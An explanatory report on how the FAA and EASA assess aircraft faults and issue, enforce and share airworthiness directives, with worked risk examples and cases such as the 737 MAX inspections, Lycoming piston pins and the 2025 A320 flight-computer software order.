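In steps six to eight, the engineers establish the cause. If the cause is obvious and the repair clear, they need only document them. If the cause is unclear or a fix has failed, they must carry out a structured causal analysis. They must also do one if the board tells them to, if the fault has killed someone or attracted great public interest, and for complex systems, including hazards that involve software, even if the cause looks plain.

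The structured analysis traces how the causes connect, and those causes can lie well beyond the broken part. A crack may be due to a supplier's manufacturing process or a maintenance manual. The FAA also tells engineers to consider whether its own rules contributed, particularly the special conditions it writes for new technology, which neither the agency nor the industry has much experience with.

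These steps overlap with the board's work. The engineer normally presents the causal analysis along with the risk figures. The board may meet several times about one fault, first to decide whether it is unsafe and later to approve the permanent repair.

In step nine, the engineer compares possible corrective actions. The manufacturer usually proposes them, and the FAA can accept or reject them or develop its own. The FAA must develop one if the manufacturer is unwilling or unable to, or has gone out of business. The options include inspections, replacement parts, software updates, operating limits and grounding, and the engineer can combine them. For example, the 787 faucet directives combined repeated inspections with a later replacement.

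For each candidate fix that a directive would impose, the engineer calculates the risk during the control program, the period in which the fix is being prepared and installed. This period starts when the board finds the condition unsafe. It includes the time needed to design the fix and write the directive, plus, on average, half of the compliance time, since some airlines will do the work early and others late. The 18 months in the example above could therefore be six months of preparation plus half of a two-year compliance period.

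If a candidate exceeds either the fleet or the individual limit, the engineer must drop it, speed it up or add to it. The engineer might shorten the interval between inspections from 200 flight hours to 100. The engineer also weighs how far each candidate reduces the risk, how much it costs, how quickly airlines can finish it and how complicated it is. The FAA describes an ideal repair as cheap, easy, quick and completely effective, with no new hazards, but concedes that none exists in practice.

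The FAA tells engineers not to extend a deadline merely because the calculated risk would allow it, and to have the work done as soon as is reasonably practical within normal maintenance schedules. In the invented example, the risk limit alone would let the fleet fly with the fault for 6.7 years, so a prompt repair depends more on this instruction than on the limit. The timing then depends on what the airlines and the FAA consider practical.

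A program may exceed its risk limit while it is under way if parts arrive late or new data show that the risk was much higher than engineers first calculated. The FAA should then consider an interim measure, such as an inspection, and the branch manager must inform the division director that the agency is temporarily accepting more risk. The agency can come to rely on interim measures, so engineers must track the permanent repair until the FAA has issued it.

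### Europe's time limits

EASA calculates the time allowed for a repair more simply. Point 21.A.3B(d)(4) of the European Part 21 requires each directive to state a compliance time. EASA's guidance on this point ties the time to the estimated catastrophe rate, which is the chance per flight hour that the fault will destroy the aircraft. For large airplanes, it suggests these average times:

| Estimated catastrophe rate per flight hour | Flight hours allowed | Calendar time |
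|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,750 | 15 months |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,000 | 12 months |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,500 | 6 months |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 750 | 3 months |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 300 | 6 weeks |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | 3 weeks |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 15 | Return to base |

In every row, the rate multiplied by the hours comes to 0.00015. Each aircraft is therefore allowed the same total risk from each fault, and reaches that limit in fewer hours when the fault is more dangerous. The limit is one fortieth of the total risk of 0.006 that an airliner would have over its life if it flew 60,000 hours with a one in ten million chance of a fatal accident per hour.

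The two regulators treat the most dangerous faults similarly. At a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁶, the FAA considers urgent action and EASA allows about three weeks. At 10⁻⁵, the FAA considers the aircraft unfit to fly, and EASA allows it only enough time to fly home.

The FAA and EASA can allow very different times for flying with lower-risk faults, because EASA's table doesn't account for how many aircraft have the fault. For example, if a fault has a catastrophe rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour and a catastrophe would kill all 150 people aboard, EASA's table allows 15 months for a fleet of any size. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, the FAA's limit of three expected deaths allows four months for a fleet of 500 and more than three years for a fleet of 50.

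The FAA's approach limits the total number of deaths, so it requires faster repairs for the most common aircraft. Under EASA's table, passengers on a rare type get the same protection as those on a common one. The FAA's limits on individual risk also protect passengers on rare types, but they would not affect this case, since 4 × 10⁻⁸ is below all of them. EASA presents its figures as an aid to engineering judgment, and can set a shorter time for a large fleet if it thinks the table is too lenient.

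### What the National Academies criticized

The 2020 law also called for the National Academies to review TARAM. Their 2022 review accepted the method's basic design, including how it multiplies probabilities along a chain of events and treats failures that occur at a constant rate separately from those caused by wear. Its criticisms concerned the input data, the checks on the results and the people who understood the method.

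Its main technical criticism was that the FAA did not adequately describe the uncertainty in its inputs, so a calculation gave one number with no indication of how far off it might be. In the invented example, the conditional probability of 0.05 might be only an engineer's judgment. If the true figure were 0.01, the fleet risk would be 0.012, and the fault would not have to go to the board. If it were 0.25, the fleet risk would be 0.3, which is 15 times the guideline.

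An engineer who settles on a middling value can also systematically underestimate the risk. If 0.01 and 0.25 are equally likely, the expected number of accidents depends on their average, 0.13. An engineer who chooses 0.05 as a compromise will report less than half the expected number.

Change 1, an amendment to the 2023 MSAD procedure, says that engineers should do a sensitivity study when uncertainty is high, particularly for severe hazards or when the estimate is more than two-thirds of the guideline. This means repeating the calculation with higher and lower values for the doubtful inputs. The study is optional, because the FAA states in the same document that only the word "must" creates a requirement. The advice also puts less emphasis on estimates below two-thirds of the guideline, although some of them may be that low only because someone guessed too low.

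For sensitivity studies, the draft handbook recommends varying one or two inputs at a time, because setting every input to its worst value at once would make the risk look unrealistically high. The FAA also tells engineers not to build safety margins into their estimates, arguing that exaggerated risks would divert staff from more dangerous faults. That is a reasonable concern when the same engineers must deal with many faults, and if everyone added a margin of a different size, nobody could rank the faults properly. But without margins, the estimates contain no allowance for error, so sensitivity studies become more important.

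The committee also found that nobody independent reviewed the analyses. Under the amended procedure, someone who did not perform the analysis must examine its assumptions and results before the case goes to the board. The reviewer can be a technical adviser, a program manager or a risk expert. This review should catch arithmetic errors and unsupported assumptions, but it is still internal, and the reviewer may be the same technical adviser who co-chairs the board. The FAA recommends, but does not require, that the people who present a case not be the ones who decide it. Where a manufacturer performs the analysis under an agreement with the FAA, each certification branch decides how thoroughly to review it.

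The third weakness was that the FAA had only one remaining expert in the method. An FAA engineer whom the 2022 report lists as retired trained the committee in TARAM in October 2021. The amended procedure requires training for all board members and refers engineers with difficult questions to a specialist section. According to the draft handbook, that section also compiles the fatal injury ratios, and the FAA is building a system that will let engineers search past analyses. These steps should make the agency less dependent on one person, but they set no minimum number of experts.

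FAA offices had also come to do the calculation in different ways. The Seattle office, for example, had its own safety manual and three spreadsheets. The committee suggested that all FAA offices use the same methods, which is one purpose of revising the handbook.

### The draft handbook

The revised handbook, PS-AIR-25-05-R1, would replace the 2011 version, but the FAA does not appear to have issued it. The accompanying policy statement is marked as a draft, the handbook has a placeholder for its date, and Change 1 still refers engineers to the 2011 policy.

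The draft's main change is to the units of fleet risk. The 2011 guidelines measure fleet risk in weighted events when deciding whether a fault is unsafe, and in deaths when deciding how quickly to fix it. The draft uses the same unit for both decisions, and that unit depends on the size of the airplane.

| Measure | 2011 | Draft, 150 or more aboard | Draft, fewer than 150 aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
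| Total uncorrected fleet risk | 0.02 weighted events | 3 deaths | 0.02 weighted events |
| Control-program fleet risk | 3 deaths | 3 deaths | 0.02 weighted events |

The draft uses whichever limit is stricter, 0.02 weighted events or three expected deaths. The two are equal for an aircraft carrying 150 people. With 300 aboard, the FAA would consider a fault unsafe at 0.01 weighted events, half the present guideline. With 50 aboard, the limit during the control program would fall from three expected deaths to one.

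This would remove an anomaly in the treatment of small airliners. The airplane with the faulty capacitor holds 78 people, and its fleet risk of 0.03 weighted events makes the fault unsafe. But that risk amounts to only 2.3 expected deaths over the fleet's entire remaining life. The limit in the 2011 guidelines is three deaths, so the FAA could take any amount of time over the repair without exceeding it. The new limit of 0.02 weighted events would set a deadline, even if a distant one.

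The draft also sets a tighter limit for the first response to a catastrophic accident on a passenger flight, which aims to prevent a second one. The limit is one expected death for the larger airplanes and 0.0067 weighted events for the smaller. In the invented example, the fault would still be unsafe, at nine expected deaths over the fleet's remaining life, and the 18-month program would still be acceptable. But if one of the 500 aircraft had already crashed, the fleet would reach the limit after 2.2 years instead of 6.7.

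The individual limits keep their 2011 values. The limits of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ during the control program apply only to passenger service, so freighter crews do not have the same protection. In the cracked-wing example, the risk to each crew member during the repair is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which on a passenger airplane would lead the FAA to consider urgent action. The draft recommends considering it for the freighters too, because the individual risk is above 10⁻⁶ and nearly one airplane would probably develop serious damage during the program.

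The worked examples in the draft's appendix do not yet match its new limits. In the freighter example, the fleet risk during the repair is 0.035 weighted events. This is acceptable under the example's guideline of 0.040, but the draft's table now sets the limit at 0.02, so an engineer who followed the example would approve a repair schedule that the new limit rules out. In the capacitor example, the chance that a burn-through leads to an uncontrolled fire is 1 in 20 in the text and 1 in 4 on the worksheet. The 1 in 4 figure would raise the fleet risk from 0.03 to 0.15. The worksheet also gives 400 days as the time until the limit is reached, but its inputs, including the combined probability of 0.005, give about 4,800 days, or 13 years.

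## What is an airworthiness directive, and how is it issued and enforced?

Once the Corrective Action Review Board decides that a fault needs a mandatory remedy, the FAA writes that remedy into an airworthiness directive. A directive is a federal regulation, so the agency must normally propose it, invite comments and answer them before it becomes binding. The FAA has two faster procedures for urgent dangers.

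### What part 39 requires

Under section 39.5 of the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA must find that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design before it issues a directive. If a mechanic's mistake has damaged a single airplane, the FAA deals with that airplane by other means.

The FAA can act before a fault appears, because the rule covers faults that are likely to develop. In November 2025 it proposed inspections around the forward galley door of 476 US-registered 737 MAX airplanes, although nobody had reported a crack in that area on a MAX. Cracks had appeared there on the previous generation of 737. Boeing traced them to scratches that workers made while removing sealant, and it builds the MAX in much the same way.

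Section 39.7 requires operators to comply with airworthiness directives, and under section 39.9 each flight without compliance is a new violation. An owner who has modified the affected part must still comply. If the modification makes the ordered work impossible, the owner must ask the FAA to approve another solution. If the aircraft is away from its workshop when the work falls due, the owner can usually get a special permit to fly it there, unless the FAA considers that flight too dangerous.

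A directive can order inspections, repairs, operating limits and changes to an airline's maintenance program. The FAA said in *Airworthiness Directives* (2001), which proposed most of the current rule's wording, that it meant to keep broad authority to choose the remedy.

### Why a directive normally takes months

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how US agencies make rules. A draft revision of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual* explains that the Act covers a directive because it legally requires people to do something or to stop doing it. The FAA must therefore publish a proposal, with its reasons, in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and give the public a chance to respond. Anyone harmed by the final directive can challenge it in court, where judges consider whether the evidence supports the FAA's facts, whether its policy conclusions are reasonable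 and how well it explained them.

The Department of Transportation requires a comment period of at least 30 days, and the FAA allowed 45 for its 737 MAX proposals. Reading and answering the comments and getting the final text through engineers, lawyers and managers takes longer. The FAA proposed a directive on connecting rods in Lycoming piston engines in August 2025 (*Airworthiness Directives; Lycoming Engines*, 2025) and published the final rule in March 2026. According to PolicyRisk (2026), a service that summarizes federal rules, it took effect on April 8, eight months after the proposal. The first 787 faucet directive took about eleven months.

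An agency that learns something new after proposing a rule may have to publish a new notice. If the FAA has proposed a change to an airplane's tail wheel, it cannot add work on the main landing gear to the final rule, even if a commenter suggests it, because nobody had a chance to object. It also cannot shorten the proposed deadline without a new notice. This is a problem when new reports show that a fault is worse than the FAA thought, though the agency may then be able to justify an urgent rule instead.

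The procedure also limits private contact with manufacturers. FAA engineers may ask a manufacturer for facts but may not show it a draft, and they must put a record in the public file of any later contact that influences the rule. This is a useful safeguard because the manufacturer nearly always knows more about the fault than anyone else who comments.

The FAA followed its ordinary process in requiring crack inspections on the 737 MAX. Boeing wrote its instructions in December 2024. On November 25, 2025, the FAA proposed making them mandatory. It published the final rule on August 6, 2026, with an effective date of September 10, almost 21 months after Boeing's instructions. The rule covers 471 US-registered airplanes and concerns the bear strap, a metal sheet that reinforces the fuselage around a door opening. According to the Associated Press report *FAA orders crack inspections for hundreds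 of Boeing 737 Max jets* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), nobody had yet found such cracks on the MAX models concerned.

The Foundation for Aviation Safety asked in a comment why the inspections could wait if any crack found would ground the airplane immediately. The FAA answered that the schedule gives mechanics several chances to find a crack before it reaches a dangerous length. That answer is sound if the estimate of crack growth is right, but the published rule does not include the estimate. Boeing was already working with airlines on the inspections, so the legal deadline probably mattered most for airlines that had not started.

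### Faster routes in the United States and Europe

An agency can skip advance notice if it finds "good cause", meaning that notice would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The FAA mostly relies on impracticability, which applies when a remedy is due sooner than the agency could collect comments and publish a final rule. Its staff may not use this exception to make up for their own delays, or set an artificially short deadline to qualify for it.

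EASA issues directives in similar ways but under different rules. Its directives are decisions under European law, not amendments to a code, and they contain no cost estimates. It normally publishes a proposed airworthiness directive for about four weeks of comment before issuing the final one. If its safety assessment shows that the matter is too urgent for consultation, it can issue a final directive immediately, or an emergency directive that takes effect within a day or two.

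| Route | When the regulator uses it | Consultation | When it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA proposal and final rule | The fault can safely wait for comments | Before adoption, usually 45 days | On a set date, about five weeks after publication in recent cases |
| FAA immediately adopted rule | The remedy is due before a comment process could finish | After adoption | On publication or soon after, often 15 days |
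| FAA emergency directive | The danger cannot wait even for publication | After the later publication | When each owner or operator receives it |
| EASA proposed and final directive | The fault can safely wait for comments | Before adoption, about four weeks | Usually two weeks after issue |
| EASA final directive without consultation | The fault needs prompt action | None beforehand | Usually within two weeks of issue |
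| EASA emergency directive | The danger is immediate | None beforehand | Usually within two days |

An FAA emergency directive binds only the people who receive it, so someone who only hears about it has no duty to comply. The FAA must email or mail it to them within 24 hours of getting the signed text. To bind everyone else, the agency must publish the same text in the Federal Register, which the draft manual says it should do within 30 days. The FAA met that target with an emergency directive for certain Airbus helicopters, which it sent to owners on January 12, 2026, and published on February 2.

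The FAA missed the target badly with a security fault in Bombardier business jets. Some of the jets' maintenance ports, which give access to onboard networks, lacked locks. Transport Canada's *Indicating/Recording Systems* (2025) required owners to fit locks within six months of January 29, 2025, and the FAA sent its own emergency directive to US owners that July. The FAA did not publish the directive until February 2026, so for seven months it may not have bound anyone who had not been sent it, such as a later buyer.

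The published version set a deadline of September 4, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026). The directive covers 1,313 US-registered airplanes at $887 each, or about $1.2 million in all. The FAA used an emergency procedure to skip public comment, yet set a deadline a year away. It may have wanted to warn owners privately before publicizing the unlocked ports, but that doesn't explain why a risk too urgent for comments could wait a year.

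### A directive taken apart

AD 2026-17-10, on piston pins in Lycoming engines, is a good example of how a directive works. Its number gives the year, the two-week period within that year, and the directive's order within that period. Numbering for emergency directives starts at 51, as in the Bombardier directive, AD 2025-14-51. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Lycoming Engines* (2026), published on August 28, contains the directive's text and the agency's reasons for it.

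**Applicability.** The directive covers certain O-235, O-540 and IO-540 engines, which power small airplanes. An engine falls under it if its serial number is on one of two lists in Lycoming's service bulletin and it contains a certain pin made between January 7, 2021, and December 15, 2025. If the owner cannot prove when Lycoming made the pin, the FAA treats it as defective. Owners with poor records may replace good pins because of this rule, but without it, missing records could exempt an engine from the directive.

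The unsafe condition arose when a supplier changed its manufacturing process, leaving tiny cracks and impurities in the metal of the pins. Lycoming reported metal particles in engine oil and two engine failures. A broken pin sheds debris that can damage bearings or block the oil supply, which may stop the engine in flight.

**Required actions and compliance times.** Owners must change the oil and check the filter and screens for metal. If they find any, they must replace the pins before the next flight. Otherwise, the deadline for replacing them depends on which list the engine is on and how long it has run with the suspect pins.

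| Engine | Oil change and inspection | New pins if there is no metal in the oil |
|---|---|---|
| On the more urgent list, over 150 hours on the pins | Before the next flight | No deadline given |
| On the more urgent list, 150 hours or less | Within 5 hours, unless done in the last 10 | Within 25 hours, and before passing 150 hours on the pins |
| On the other list | Within 5 hours, unless done in the last 10 | When a mechanic next removes an affected cylinder, or at the next overhaul |

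The missing deadline for replacing the pins in the first row looks like an oversight, since the FAA considered these engines dangerous enough to ground until owners checked the oil. Owners may not install the suspect pins in any engine from now on, and this ban has no end date.

Compliance times can also be given in landings or calendar dates. The FAA generally prefers hours or landings for faults that come from use, and calendar time for corrosion, which continues while an airplane is parked. Many directives combine a limit with a grace period. For example, an owner might have to inspect a part before 5,000 flight hours or within 300 hours of the directive taking effect, whichever is later, so that older airplanes are not all grounded on the first day.

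**Cost estimate.** The FAA estimated two hours of labor at $85 an hour and $2,200 in parts, or $2,370 per engine and $2,268,090 for 957 engines. The total would be lower if some owners had already done the work or if Lycoming paid for some of it under warranty. It excludes the income owners lose while their airplanes are in the workshop, because the FAA tells its staff to count only labor and parts.

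**Relation to the manufacturer's bulletin.** Lycoming called its bulletin "mandatory", but the bulletin had no legal force in itself. The directive adopted the bulletin's lists and replacement procedure, left out the request to return parts to the factory, and added the five-hour oil check. If a directive and a bulletin conflict, the directive prevails.

The FAA justified immediate adoption by saying that the cracks are hard to detect before a pin fails, and that 25 hours of flying leaves no time for comments. But the bulletin is dated March 12, more than five months before the FAA issued the directive. The FAA could have collected comments in that time if the danger was clear in March, and it should have explained what changed if the danger became clear only later.

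### Temporary and permanent remedies

The FAA calls a temporary measure, such as the repeated inspections for the 787 faucet, an "interim action", and it calls the permanent repair that ends it a "terminating action".

The split between the two partly reflects the law on good cause. An inspection that owners must do within days can justify an urgent rule, but a modification due in two years cannot, because the public has time to comment on it. The FAA must therefore justify each requirement separately, and it risks what it calls "bootstrapping" if it adds the modification to the urgent rule. It can instead offer the modification as an option in the first directive and then propose to make it compulsory in a second.

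In February 2026 the FAA issued a directive on excessive heat in the 737 MAX, after crews had twice been unable to control temperatures in the cabin and cockpit. FlightGlobal (2026) reported that a circuit breaker had tripped and closed the doors that admit cooling air to the air conditioning. The directive took effect on February 24 without a prior comment period and required operators to add emergency checklists to the flight manual within 30 days as a temporary remedy. It applied to 2,119 airplanes worldwide, 771 of them on the US register, according to Reuters figures cited by the International Federation of Airworthiness.

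A new checklist is quick and cheap, but it leaves the fault in place and relies on the crew to respond correctly in a hot cockpit. In July the FAA issued another directive after identifying a different electrical fault with the same effect, according to Air Data News' *FAA issues new 737 MAX directive over cabin overheating risk*. AeroCorner's *Where the 737 MAX Cabin-Overheating Fix Actually Stands* (2026) noted that Boeing was still working on the permanent fix.

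Regulators sometimes issue a directive before anyone knows what the permanent remedy should be. After a rod that controls the angle of a rotor blade broke in flight on an Airbus H160 helicopter, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Helicopters* (2026) ordered operators to inspect the rods' bearings and report the results. Such reports show how common the damage is across the fleet, which the original accident or incident rarely reveals.

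### Alternative methods and the 737-9 grounding

Under 39.19, anyone may propose a different way of meeting a directive, or a different deadline, if it provides an acceptable level of safety. The operator usually sends the request to its FAA inspector, who may add comments and forwards it to the manager of the office named in the directive. Nobody may use the alternative until the manager approves it. Without this option, the FAA would have to amend the directive whenever an airplane had an unusual repair or an airline had a better tool.

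In the crack directive, the FAA also lets a unit within Boeing approve alternative repairs. The unit's members are Boeing employees whom the FAA has authorized to make such findings on its behalf. This gets airlines answers faster, but it raises the same conflict of interest as letting manufacturers analyze their own faults. The FAA still decides what the unit may approve, and the repair must meet the standards under which the FAA certified the airplane.

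Airlines may have to go through this process even for small repairs. United asked the FAA to count small repairs within the limits of Boeing's repair manual as no repair at all, so that it would not have to seek special instructions for them. The FAA refused because even a minor repair might require more frequent inspections of the area.

The FAA can issue a directive before the details of the required inspection are settled, as it did when it grounded the Boeing 737-9 in January 2024. On January 5, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The next day the FAA issued emergency directive AD 2024-02-51, which stopped about 171 airplanes worldwide from flying until their operators had inspected them and corrected any faults. The directive required operators to use a method that the manager of the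 FAA's Continued Operational Safety Branch would approve later, because nobody had yet worked out what the inspection should involve.

The FAA approved a first set of instructions two days later, but Boeing had to revise them, and the airplanes stayed grounded. The agency then asked for data from inspections of 40 airplanes before it would approve a final version. It approved that version on January 24, and Alaska resumed flights with the type on January 26. The instructions covered the bolts, guide tracks and fittings that hold the plug in place. Press reports often described the approved instructions as an alternative method of compliance. Strictly, they supplied a method that the directive had left unspecified, though the same official grants both kinds of approval.

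Leaving the method open let the FAA ground the airplanes within a day and change the inspection twice without issuing a new rule. But the public had no formal say in the conditions for returning to service. That seems acceptable for a three-week grounding but would be harder to defend for a requirement that lasted years.

### Replacing one directive with another

If the FAA needs to change the substance of a directive, for example to cover more aircraft, shorten a deadline or make a permanent repair compulsory, it issues a new one that supersedes it. The new directive gets its own number, and the agency deletes the old one from part 39. The FAA corrects a minor error, such as a wrong telephone number, with just a correction notice.

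The Lycoming directive lasted less than three months before the FAA replaced it in November 2026 with AD 2026-22-13. The new directive took effect on November 24 and added engine models, including versions of the O-320 and IO-320. AVweb (2026) reported an estimated cost of $4,325 per engine, up from $2,370, and a total of about $4.1 million. The estimated number of engines stayed at 957 despite the added models, which suggests at least one of the two estimates was wrong.

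Work done under an old directive generally counts toward the new one if it meets the same requirement, and newly added aircraft get their own deadlines. But an owner who found that the August text did not apply could not safely assume the same in November. Operators therefore have to keep checking for new directives, which the FAA lists every two weeks.

A directive stays in force even after everyone has complied. The FAA will not remove one merely because the manufacturer says every aircraft has been repaired, since the unsafe design is still approved and somebody could put the old part back. The directive also applies to aircraft that enter the US register later.

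### How many there are, and how the FAA enforces them

The FAA issues about 300 directives a year. It numbers its amendments to part 39 consecutively, and AD 2025-04-11, a Bombardier directive listed in Aviation Week's *Airworthiness Directives* in early 2025, was amendment 22969. A year later, the final rule on Lycoming connecting rods, also titled *Airworthiness Directives; Lycoming Engines* (2026), was amendment 23271, which is 302 higher. The numbers rose by 332 between a second Bombardier directive, which Aviation Week listed in August 2025, and the piston-pin directive of August 2026. These counts include a few amendments that removed directives. EASA issues slightly fewer than 300 directives of its own a year, judging by its emergency order on Airbus A320 software, which was number 268 of 2025 in late November.

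Under 14 CFR 91.417, an aircraft's owner or operator must keep records showing the status of every applicable directive, including its number, the method of compliance and, for repeated inspections, when the next one is due. Whoever does the work signs for it. Airlines have a similar duty under their own rules. The records go with the aircraft when it is sold.

A privately owned airplane is checked mainly at its annual inspection, when an authorized mechanic must confirm that it complies with applicable directives before approving its return to service. At airlines, FAA inspectors examine samples of records and aircraft. European aircraft undergo a periodic airworthiness review that covers compliance with directives. The FAA has no central register showing which aircraft have complied, so it can miss an error that an airline has copied into the records of its whole fleet.

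The FAA can suspend or revoke the certificate of a pilot or an airline, or seek a fine. In 2024 Congress raised the basic maximum fine for larger companies from $25,000 to $75,000 per violation. Each flight counts as a separate violation, so the maximum total grows quickly, but actual penalties are far lower. In 2010 the agency proposed fining American Airlines $24.2 million for 14,278 flights by MD-80 airplanes whose wheel-well wiring did not meet a 2006 directive. This was about $1,700 per flight, when the maximum was $25,000.

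An airline that discovers its own violation can generally avoid a fine by telling the FAA promptly, stopping the violation at once and correcting the cause. Stopping matters most, because an airline that reports a missed inspection but keeps flying the airplane continues to break the law, as Southwest Airlines did.

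## Who acts when the same aircraft type flies in many countries?

The FAA oversees the design of the Boeing 787, but most 787s are on foreign registers, where an FAA directive has no legal force of its own. The same is true of EASA's directives for European-designed aircraft registered in the United States. Under international rules, therefore, the state of design, which approved the aircraft type, looks for faults in it and decides on remedies. The state of registry, where an individual aircraft is registered, decides what its owner must do.

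### How Annex 8 divides the work

Under ICAO's *Annex 8 — Airworthiness of Aircraft* (2010; newer editions exist), the state of design must send every country that has registered the aircraft any general information it has found necessary for keeping the type safe. ICAO calls this mandatory continuing airworthiness information, and it usually takes the form of an airworthiness directive. The state of design must also tell those countries if it suspends or revokes the type certificate. For airplanes over 5,700 kilograms and helicopters over 3,175, it needs a system for receiving fault reports, deciding whether and when to act, and developing and publishing a remedy. EASA does this work for EU members, so it is the lead authority for the Airbus A320.

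The state of registry has to tell the state of design when it first registers an aircraft of a given type. If it doesn't, the state of design has to send it information only on request. When it receives a foreign directive, the state of registry may adopt it directly, or assess it and take "appropriate action". Annex 8 does not define "appropriate", so a state that assesses a directive and decides to do nothing has not clearly broken the rule.

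For heavier aircraft, the state of registry must make sure that defect reports reach the organization responsible for the type design, which is normally the manufacturer, not its regulator. This makes sense for speed, because the manufacturer's engineers can interpret the reports. But the lead authority then depends on the company for reports from abroad, as the FAA depends on Boeing for reports about 787s registered in other countries. A state of registry that issues its own mandatory order must also send it to the state of design.

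One airplane can have several states of design. If its engines were designed in another country, that country's authority sends its findings to the state that oversees the whole aircraft. If a company in a third country designed a modification, the authority there must inform every state that has the modified aircraft on its register. An aircraft can also be built outside the country where it was designed. Airbus, for example, assembles some A320s in Alabama. The two governments then need an agreement that the factory will help the design company assess reports from service.

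### Adopting another authority's directive

The FAA has to issue its own directive under part 39 rather than forward a European one to American owners. Its Order 8040.5 sets out the procedure. The agency normally accepts the foreign authority's findings and does not repeat the risk analysis, but it still has to make the usual finding of an unsafe condition and, unless the matter is urgent, wait for comments.

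The Diamond DA50 C, a small propeller airplane from Austria, is an example of the delay this can cause. Flap actuators had failed on some of these airplanes, and investigators found that a failed actuator could interfere with the ailerons, the surfaces that bank the airplane. One pilot had lost some aileron control. EASA issued a directive on July 15, 2026. The FAA proposed its own in November and would take comments until December 28 (AVweb, 2026). American owners therefore have no legal duty to act for at least five months after the European directive.

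Under the proposal, owners would have a further 50 flight hours or 12 months after the American rule takes effect, whichever comes first, to do a first inspection, and 100 hours or 12 months to install a modified actuator. Someone who flies less than 50 hours a year could lawfully leave the actuator unexamined until 2028. Only 30 DA50 Cs are on the US register, and the work costs at most $2,760 per airplane, so careful owners will probably not wait for the FAA. It is still odd that the process takes so long when another authority has already done the engineering, the fleet is small and the inspection costs $85.

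In Europe, by contrast, a directive from the state of design of an imported aircraft applies by default, unless EASA issues a different decision before the directive takes effect, according to SKYbrary. SKYbrary's entry relies partly on an EU regulation that has since been replaced, but EASA's 2026 directives cite the successor for the same basic duty to carry out every applicable directive. A new FAA directive on the 787 should therefore bind European operators without any further European rule.

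EASA adopts American directives automatically, so they protect European passengers even when EASA's staff are slow. American passengers have to wait for the FAA to act before a European directive protects them. But EASA can also adopt mistakes this way, because it has only until a foreign directive takes effect to spot an error, which may be a day or less for an emergency order. American operators get a chance to point out errors before most foreign directives bind them.

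For some foreign directives, the FAA now incorporates the other authority's text by reference, which makes that text legally binding in the United States, and lists only the exceptions. This shortens the drafting but not the consultation. The FAA used this method for the largest urgent order of recent years.

### The A320 software order

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancun to Newark at 35,000 feet, in clear and smooth air, when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, according to the NTSB's account as reproduced by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). Of the 124 people on board, four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

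France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, takes part because Airbus is based there. According to its notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the upset lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened while control was switching between the airplane's elevator aileron computers (ELACs). These computers send commands to the elevators, which pitch the nose up or down, and to the ailerons.

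JetBlue's mechanics used the flight data to trace the problem to the second of the two computers, replaced it, tested the system and returned the airplane to service. The airline told the FAA this in a service difficulty report, which AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes. The trade press had the story by November 5, in AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025). The identity of the computer was therefore public more than three weeks before any regulator acted. But readers couldn't tell from a report of one bad unit, already replaced, that thousands of others shared the weakness.

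That took an analysis of the design. The NTSB sent the computers to their maker, Thales, in France, and its investigators attended the examination. Meanwhile, Airbus reviewed the flight control system and identified a concern with the software's design. Airbus (2025) announced on November 28 that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Its alert to airlines named one combination, the "ELAC B" computer running software version L104. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move on their own and overload the aircraft's structure.

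EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), issued the same day without full consultation, made Airbus's alert compulsory. Operators had to replace or modify each affected computer before the first flight after 23:59 UTC on November 29. Each aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. EASA published no estimate of the risk, but these terms are close to "return to base", the shortest repair deadline in its own table.

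The FAA also sent out an emergency directive on the same day. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), it required operators to comply with EASA's text with a few exceptions, one of which changed the effective date. EASA's order took effect late on November 29, while the FAA's took effect for each operator on receipt. Read literally, an American airline that received the order on Friday afternoon had to fix an affected airplane before it flew again, while a European airline could keep flying one unfixed until late on Saturday. It's hard to see a safety reason for that difference, which seems to come from the American rule on actual notice.

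For most of the aircraft, the fix was to go back to the previous software, L103+. These made up about two thirds of the affected fleet and needed about two hours each, according to Reporter.gr's Greek news report *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*. The rest, probably hundreds of aircraft, might need new hardware. The airline data company ch-aviation (2025) understood that these were mostly older A320s and that mechanics could load the software on newer ones between flights.

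| Fleet | Airplanes in the A320 family | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | over 11,300 | about 6,000 |
| US register | 2,007 | about 550 |
| American Airlines | about 480 | about 340 at first count |
| Delta | not given | fewer than 50 |
| United | not given | none |

The airline figures come from Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320*, a news report from the first day, the Friday after Thanksgiving. American expected to finish most of its airplanes by Saturday. The FAA estimated labor at $255 per airplane, or $140,250 for the 550 on the US register. It had no figures for parts, and its estimates never include canceled flights, which were presumably the larger expense for the airlines.

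On Monday, December 1, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 of the 6,000 aircraft still needed the work. More than 98 percent of an affected fleet spread over many countries could therefore fly again within three days of the alert. The permanent repair for the 787 faucet took more than three years. This comparison somewhat favors the A320 order, because airlines already had a tested earlier version of the software and could load it in two hours. Without that version, the same directive would have grounded about half of the A320 family until Airbus wrote a new one.

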